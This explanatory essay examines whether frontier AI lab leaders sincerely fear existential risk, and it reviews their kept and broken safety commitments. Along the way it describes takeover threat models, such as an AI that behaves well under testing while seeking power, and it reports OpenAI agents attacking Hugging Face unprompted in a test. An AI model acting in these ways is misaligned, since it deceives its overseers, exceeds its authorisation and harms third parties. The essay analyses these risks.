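# Can the leaders of frontier AI labs be relied on to take existential risk seriously, and should they be replaced or worked with?

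## The people in charge and the choice between replacing them and working with them

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders have warned that the technology could kill everyone or that humans could permanently lose control of it, but they continue to build it.

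People who share that worry disagree about what to do with such leaders. Some want them replaced. Others take jobs in their companies, test their models or argue with them in private, because they believe a worried chief executive is better than an indifferent one. Still others campaign against the labs in public. Choosing among these approaches requires some idea of who the leaders are, what they fear, and what would have to happen for their fear to change anything.

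### Who leads the labs

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and was still speaking in that role at the start of December 2026, according to TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026). Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president. Both are named on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The siblings and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Its shares began trading in November 2026, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) puts its market value at the end of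 the first day at $1.75 trillion.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president. In a memo that Euronext carried, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person in all areas.

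Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang is its chief AI officer. Wang joined in 2025, after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale AI, the data-labelling company he founded. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes his recruitment.

Elon Musk's xAI is now a division of SpaceX, where he is chief executive. The two companies merged early in 2026, and the lab became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In October Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). Michael Nicolls is the division's president, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

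At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the person who heads the AI work does not have final authority. Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, Wang to Zuckerberg and Nicolls to Musk, so anyone who proposes replacing "the leader" of one of these labs has to specify which person they mean.

### Existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The 17 AI safety specialists interviewed by McLean (2024) for *Big Picture AI Safety* most often had in mind the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That would include both extinction and a future in which people survive but have lost any say over what happens. Such a loss of control could arrive gradually.

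The scenario McLean heard most often was an AI takeover. A company builds a highly capable system that pursues goals on its own (researchers call such a system agentic), and those goals differ somewhat from the ones its makers intended. The system may behave well under testing, because bad behaviour would prompt its makers to alter it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, which researchers call instrumental convergence, so the system pursues all three until nobody can stop it. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it. Some worried more about deliberate misuse, or about slower damage such as extreme inequality and the collapse of institutions. Four emphasised recklessness or carelessness inside AI companies, where the character of a lab's leader matters. Adam Gleave, one of the interviewees,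 was unsure whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent a takeover. If it would not be, much of the problem would remain even under an admirable chief executive.

The worry is greater if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, because progress may then outrun anyone's ability to check it. Kavukcuoglu has said that Google's models already help develop their successors and that people will continue to oversee the process (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). According to the Los Angeles Times, Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI.

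Researchers have doubted several parts of this picture. A language model on its own has no long-term goals, which most takeover scenarios require. Gleave told McLean that developers would eventually run out of training data. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, recalled that many people once expected general intelligence to grow out of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and wondered whether people were making the same mistake about language models. These interviews took place in 2023 and early 2024, and the doubts about capability now look weaker. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, with Claude's help, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). The doubt about goals remains stronger, because skill at mathematics is not evidence of a drive to take control. Everyone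 McLean interviewed took the risk at least somewhat seriously. Someone outside that group could fairly add that the takeover scenario needs several uncertain steps in a row, and that a company which calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

### Boards, public benefit corporations and safety frameworks

A board of directors has formal authority over a company. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions, while managers run the business from day to day. Independent directors hold no job in the company and are meant to check those who do. Boards assign particular subjects to committees, and Anthropic's has one for safety and risk, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Most large American companies now elect every director each year. Anthropic will adopt a staggered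 board once most of its founders have gone. About a third of the seats on a staggered board are up for election at a time, so a hostile buyer cannot win a majority in one vote. Formal authority can still be weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' money against a stated public purpose. They must also weigh the interests of people affected by the company's activities, as Stokel-Walker explained in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Anthropic, which has just gone public, has this form, and OpenAI moved its commercial business into it in October 2025. The duty does not rank safety above profit, so a board could defend holding a model back for six months, and in many circumstances it could also defend releasing the same model on time.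 But directors cannot claim that the law obliges them to seek the highest return. Few such corporations have publicly traded shares, and those few are far smaller than Anthropic, so there is little experience of how the duty holds up under pressure from the stock market. Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026 to cofound a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop, said that operating outside a public company leaves room for decisions that do not serve the company's purest financial interest, according to Nolan.

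A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Typically the lab sets a threshold for a capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, tests new models against it and requires stronger safeguards for models that cross it. Under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker noted. A lab writes its own framework and can change it. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed thresholds that all labs would share. Each lab would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before passing the next threshold, so that cautious labs would not fall behind the others. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns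 4* (2026) summarizes the proposal.

### What it means to rely on a leader

A leader is reliable, as the term is used here, if he or she would sacrifice the lab's revenue, time or competitive position to lower risk when it matters, and not merely voice concern. A clear example is holding back a finished model while a rival sells a comparable one.

The definition requires a leader to give something up because a cynical chief executive can give the speech and fund the safety team just as a frightened one can. An observer can tell them apart only when caution requires a sacrifice. "When it matters" excludes delays that come too late or hold up a harmless product. The definition also concerns what a leader *would* do in a situation that may not have arisen yet, so past conduct is evidence about reliability but cannot settle it. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, made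 the basic demand that a warning must at some point lead to a decision about what the company will do differently.

Whether a leader is sincere about existential risk is a separate question from whether they can be relied on. A sincere leader may still give way under pressure. A leader with no fear of AI may shelve a dangerous model because a regulator insists, but then the public is relying on the regulator.

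Between a leader's concern and a safer outcome lie five links, and the chain can break at any of them.

1. Belief. The leader has to think that the danger is real, and near enough to bear on this year's decisions. Belief can also point the wrong way, if the leader concludes that the safest course is to get there first.
2. Promise. The belief has to become a commitment definite enough that others can tell when the lab has broken it. Conditions weaken promises. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did.
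3. Incentive. Keeping the promise must not cost more than the leader and those around him or her will bear. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) thought that concern for the share price might cloud a decision to delay a risky model.
4. Legal power. The leader needs the authority to stop a project and to make the decision stick against directors, founders, investors or a parent company. If the leader is unwilling, somebody else needs the authority to overrule him or her.
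5. Decision. Someone has to act at the right moment, on test results that may be ambiguous. It helps to know who that someone is. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus sending such questions to the board.

Evidence that one link holds is therefore weak evidence that all five do. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. These figures are invented, and the links are not really independent, since a leader with strong convictions is more likely to make binding promises and to build a board that enforces them. But most public argument about lab leaders is about the first link, whether they believe what they say, and the other links can fail even if they do believe it.

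### Replacing, working with, opposing

"Replace the leaders" can mean at least five things. The narrowest is appointing a new chief executive. This leaves the owners, staff and competitors as they were, so its value depends on who would take over and whether that person would act more safely. Investors will also have a view. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the day Hassabis stepped back, though Dean's departure became public the same day and may account for part of the fall.

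A new board changes who can overrule the chief executive but may leave the same person in the job. People can also start a rival lab, as Anthropic's founders did, and try to outdo the existing leaders rather than remove them. This adds a competitor and strengthens the race dynamic, in which each lab is under pressure to be less cautious because a rival may otherwise get ahead.

Closing a lab goes further, but its engineers and chips would still be available to other labs. SpaceX already rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models are ahead of its own. Anthropic's share of that business is roughly $3.1 billion a month, according to New York Times figures reported by IBTimes UK. Closing one lab could just enlarge the others unless the same rule applied to all of them. State control would put officials in the executives' place, either through public ownership or through binding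 orders about the work. Officials face less pressure from shareholders than executives do, but more from rival governments.

"Working with" the leaders covers equally varied arrangements. An employee gains knowledge, some influence over daily choices, and usually a financial stake. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. An adviser gives up less than an employee but also sees less. An evaluator tests models or practices, either from outside or, if embedded, with continuing access inside the lab. Private persuasion requires only a leader who will listen, not a formal position, but it leaves no record that others could use to judge whether it worked.

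Public opposition is a third course, which includes protests, lawsuits, campaigns for restrictive laws and resignations accompanied by open letters. Umoh describes an insider's choice in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, as one between "voice" (staying to try to change the institution, which brings access) and "exit" (leaving, which brings freedom to speak). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The safety field has argued over these courses for years. When McLean asked about the movement's mistakes, some interviewees named its support for the leading companies, which they thought had contributed to the race. Others named extreme positions that put people off, or the campaign for a pause.

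Replacing a lab's leaders and working with them can overlap. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board, so he is both working with the company and part of a changed board. It is harder to keep access to a company while openly opposing its leaders, because an evaluator or adviser who called for the chief executive's removal would usually need that executive's permission to stay.

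## What lab leaders say about extinction, and whether they mean it

Several of the people who now run frontier labs called AI a threat to human survival before they had any AI to sell. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to summoning a demon. In February 2015, when Sam Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he sent Musk a private email, which became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. He and Musk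 launched OpenAI with several others that December.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on the risks to 2016, well before Anthropic was founded. The paper he links to, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with Paul Christiano and others, is mostly about ordinary accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. There is less early evidence of Demis Hassabis's views. His DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the number one risk for the century. Hassabis has since declined to put a figure on the danger but insisted that it is not zero.

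Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, in 2017 called people who drum up doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". In July 2025, when he announced that Meta would build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), he acknowledged that it would raise "novel safety concerns", a much weaker warning than one of extinction.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and urged the world to make reducing it a priority. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but Zuckerberg and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did not. Musk was not among the original signatories either, although in March, the month he incorporated xAI, he had signed an open letter asking every lab to stop training its most powerful systems for six months.

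### The warnings of 2026

The tone sharpened over 2026. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. But he also told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant believing that disaster is inevitable or thinking about the risk in a quasi-religious way. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024.

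By September Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every lab, having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and seeking an understanding with authoritarian governments. Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council later that month.

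Both companies published again on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, safety standards that rise with a model's capability, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes them as saying that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants exactly what its makers intended, might be "beyond our control" if it were far beyond our understanding. This goes further than most warnings about takeover, which concern an AI whose goals differ from its makers'.

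People have explained statements like these in four ways: the leaders believe what they say, are advertising, want rules that hurt their competitors, or are trying to attract staff. A leader can have all four motives at once. But each would lead to somewhat different behaviour, so the leaders' record is some evidence of how much weight each explanation deserves.

### Sincere belief

Leaders who sincerely believe AI could cause extinction should have said so before there was money in AI, should also say so in private, and should keep saying so when it is awkward. Altman's email to Musk does well on the first two tests, because he wrote it privately and before he had an AI company. But he also had a motive for raising the danger. He was sounding out Musk, a rich man, about starting an AI project, and he argued for it by citing the danger of leaving the work to Google.

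Old statements are also weak evidence of present belief, because people whose fortunes come to depend on a technology tend to find it less frightening. Amodei, however, has become more frightened. His reasons are the speed-up and the July attack, which outsiders can examine and which ought to change a person's mind.

Altman has been less consistent. In May 2023 he asked a Senate committee for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, under a president hostile to AI regulation, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He called for limits in November 2026, after sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections that, according to The Business Times, made safety legislation more likely. He may have changed his mind twice for good reasons, but the changes also fit the politics of the time. In the post that accompanied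 the essay, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he acknowledged that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about, and added: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

The best corroboration comes from people who have worked for these leaders and could tell whether their fear was an act. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he could have accused his former employers of faking their fear, but he accused them of gambling with people's lives instead.

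### Hype

One explanation is that the warnings are advertising for a powerful product. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, blames the talk of danger on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Trump calls it a "HOAX" designed to help China. Experts and former government evaluators quoted there also suspected commercial motives, as Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking new capital and preparing to sell shares.

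If talk of extinction helped sell AI, other companies selling AI should have used it too. Meta needs customers and researchers as badly as OpenAI does, yet Zuckerberg spent years playing the danger down. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in December 2023 that AI was much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies in general use fear as hype, but only moderate evidence, because the companies are in different businesses. Meta makes its money from advertising and for years gave its models away, which would be hard to defend if the models might kill people. Amazon rents out computers and has put billions into Anthropic, so other people's alarm does it little harm. Each company's stated view of the danger happens to suit what it sells, which is a reason to discount both the alarm and the reassurance somewhat, and by about the same amount.

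The sceptics have a stronger argument from timing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that Amodei's second essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The blogger objects that outsiders never saw the original date and cannot audit the new one. The shares rose about 7% that morning, but index funds had to buy the stock the same day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused. Some investors also found commercial news in the essay. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped up the work.

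The content of the warnings fits hype less well. An advertiser would choose a distant, flattering danger. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes roughly that accusation in the ABC News article, where she says that talk of existential risk pushes aside harms that exist already, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. But Amodei built his September essay around agents breaking into another company's systems, and said that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. That would worry a bank deciding whether to give such agents access to its network.

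### Rules that hurt competitors

A company can gain from regulation if the rules cost its rivals more than they cost it. An executive seeking this advantage would ask for requirements that his lab already meets and newcomers cannot afford. He would also want a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws (preemption), and protection from lawsuits for any company that complies.

Amodei's five principles match the first part of this description better than the second. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and publishes risk reports, so it has a head start on complying. He also backs three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hold back Chinese competitors. OpenAI supports the same bills. But on preemption and lawsuits, he takes positions that would cost Anthropic money. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed,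 and he says that obeying it should not shield a company that fails to take reasonable care. Mynavi News reports that the requirements would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would therefore spare the small start-ups that incumbents are usually accused of crushing. In a May 2023 essay, Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever similarly asked regulators not to apply the same standards to "technology far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

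The waiting period is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz understood Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and Amodei is asking Congress to slow that automation. Whether this is a sacrifice depends on who is ahead when the law takes effect, since the leader gives up the most. OpenAI says in its essay that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost". A rule that bound every lab would remove that disadvantage. Executives would want such a rule whether they were frightened of AI or calculating their company's advantage, so their support for common rules is weak evidence of their motives.

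Another problem for this explanation is that the rules may be too weak to hurt anyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy.

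### Recruitment

One explanation is that lab leaders voice concern about extinction because it helps them hire. The best AI researchers can choose among employers, and many of them worry about the technology.

Amodei openly describes using recruitment to spread responsible practices to other labs. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one such practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says those companies become much more interested in it once a few candidates have done so. He presents this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which labs compete on safety for staff and customers. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could lead rival firms to overestimate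 how much researchers care about safety.

So recruitment is a real motive for talking about extinction, by the chief executive's own account. But it is a weak alternative to sincere belief as an explanation, because such talk only helps recruitment if many well-informed researchers are themselves afraid, and their fear would still need explaining. Recruitment does help explain Meta, since a company that recruits mainly with very large pay offers has less need to say what worried researchers want to hear about extinction.

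### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The length is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear these risks, because companies about to sell shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A long list is also an easy way to protect against lawsuits.

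Anthropic's prospectus tells investors that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It attributes such concerns to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers, officials and others in the industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. That sentence doesn't make clear whether the people running the company share the concern. In his September essay, Amodei had written in the first person that he had become convinced, and had given a date range for a disaster. The prospectus also tends to present danger as damage to the business. If models develop too fast for Anthropic to make them safe, the consequences it names are accidents, trouble with regulators and a loss of reputation.

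This is partly because a risk section exists to tell shareholders how they might lose money. Mowshowitz still thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as normal as possible.

Investors got the calmest version, which counts against the hype explanation, because hype would have given them the most frightening one. It also counts against sincerity, because shareholders most need to know that the company may one day give up their money to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic did tell them something like this, though. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus had already mentioned the training delay and warned that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow the company relative to competitors. That makes the delay more believable, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

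OpenAI's public tone varies too, more by occasion than by audience. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the company as optimistic and gives the risks a couple of sentences. In an August interview, Altman's main worry was that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), but three months later he worried that nobody would control it.

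### "Please stop everyone, including us"

A critic can accept that the leaders are frightened and still find their requests strange. The leaders say the work is dangerous, then ask to continue it under supervision. Someone who believed an industry might kill everyone would presumably ask governments to shut all of it down, starting with their own company.

In November Amodei replied that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make AI safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. In September he had said that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on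 bacteria. He thinks that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's first objection applies only to a pause that leaves somebody out, and would disappear if China also stopped and inspectors could confirm it. His other two would apply even to a worldwide pause. Mowshowitz therefore repeats the blogger Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would not, and thinks he should say so. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how Amodei would discover that it could not, although the promise to stop depends on that discovery.

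Altman and Brockman make a similar promise. They write that if building superintelligence meant people losing control of their future, OpenAI would choose not to build it at all, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their limit isn't fixed. It would rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable, and labs would mark the thresholds partly with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is about right if the lab decides when confidence has grown enough, but too harsh if someone outside the lab does.

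The November essays answer the second half of the complaint better than the first. Amodei now asks for a law that would let officials block training, internal use or release at any frontier lab, including Anthropic, which goes well beyond asking for guidelines. But neither he nor Altman asks anyone to use such a power today. That is consistent with Amodei's beliefs about the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely, but it gives critics who doubt those beliefs little reason to change their minds.

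### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Another argument broke out in November over what the leaders would consider a good outcome. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees favoured letting AI systems more capable than people make some of society's decisions. Critics called this "handover". A spokeswoman replied that Amodei supports human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine oversight, according to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026).

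Amodei answered at length on 25 November. He denied wanting to hand human free will to AI systems, and said that even the promise of safer or more efficient decisions would not justify giving up democratic legitimacy. He distinguished automating a task, such as driving a car or writing a program, from transferring authority over society. He said he did worry about one kind of automation, letting Claude develop its own successors without effective human supervision. His critics could point to his essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which explored scenarios where AI systems distribute resources according to criteria derived from human values. He pointed to a different passage, where AI helps citizens organise their opinions and reach agreement but the citizens still make the decisions.

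Alexandr Wang of Meta had published his own essay three days earlier. He rejected the idea of a handover and objected to treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely. The objection is fair, but it also suits Meta, which competes with Anthropic and is building superintelligence too. Mowshowitz was not satisfied with anyone's denials. He wrote in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", and argued that strong pressures will push people to let a superintelligence decide.

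The disagreement matters for judging sincerity because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. A leader could be sincerely terrified of extinction yet not worry much about people losing their say over the future, which others would also count as an existential catastrophe. Amodei's reply suggests that he does worry about it. Neither his reply nor anyone else's explains how people would keep authority over systems that outperformed them at nearly everything.

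### What sincerity would establish

The leaders who warn of extinction probably believe their warnings. The evidence for this is strongest for Amodei and weaker for Altman, whose requests have changed with the political climate. There is less evidence to go on for Hassabis. Musk's early alarm is easier to document than whether it influenced what he did next.

If lab leaders mean what they say about extinction, outsiders can reason with them. Test results and incidents might change what they do, as the July attack seems to have changed Amodei's view of slowing down. They might also listen to an adviser who brings bad news. Their estimates of the danger are also some evidence of how large it is, because they see unreleased models that nobody else sees.

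Lab leaders can sincerely believe what they say and still have poor judgement. Amodei may honestly think that Anthropic can build AI safely and be wrong, and an honest mistake would do as much harm as a cynical one. Fearing a technology also doesn't settle what to do about it. In 2015, Altman started a lab partly because he feared AI and doubted that anyone could stop it.

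## Which safety promises were kept

Promises are a better test of a lab's leaders than speeches, because outsiders can compare a promise with what the company did afterwards. Since 2023 the labs have kept some promises that required little of them, but have weakened or withdrawn demanding ones before they had to act on them.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and warned that such systems could lead to human extinction. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead the team. Leike tweeted that 20% was "not a small amount", according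 to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between budgets. Most of these people said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported, and one said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it.

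OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing rather than on theories about controlling later ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes do not explain the missing computing power. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike complained under his own name that his team had been "struggling for compute".

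OpenAI worded the pledge loosely, which gives it some defence. It promised the computing power to a problem and expected many teams to contribute, so work outside Superalignment could count. Nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027. On the other hand, the pledge was becoming easier to keep, because it covered a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the whole pledge would come to 2% of the new total.

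Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that OpenAI had either abandoned public safety for profit or never meant its warnings. He thought that even an honest change of mind could not excuse closing a safety team so soon. But OpenAI's managers may have meant their July pledge and then decided, each time they allocated chips, that a product needed them more. In that case the problem would be their incentives rather than their beliefs, but the researchers would be just as short of chips.

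### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to publish reports on their models, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Some of the wording was vague, such as a commitment "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Nine more companies signed later, but xAI was not among them.

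*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the question asked. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about three quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80%, Google 76.7% and Meta 66.7%. The average for all 16 companies was 53%.

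Some of these points reflect promises the labs plainly kept. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute examine their models directly, and they alone earned the point for sharing information with government. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk on the list. But neither earned the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which went only to Google and the start-up Inflection. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero.

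Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, which can understate or overstate what a company does. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero, although some secrecy about security is sensible. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

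A stricter promise followed in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments secured a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Twenty companies eventually signed, this time including xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By that paper's count, eight of the 20 had not published a framework.

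OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul. This was easy for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks they had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The frameworks from Meta and xAI are better evidence that the promise changed what companies did.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a lab has kept its promise not to develop a dangerous model, because the lab can rewrite its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how xAI put specific thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had hacking capabilities that exceeded the draft's thresholds.

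### Late and missing safety reports

A lab usually publishes a model card or system card that describes what a model can do and how the lab tested it. The card is most useful on the day of release, when people begin to use the model. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without one, although xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations. xAI published a card about six weeks later, in August.

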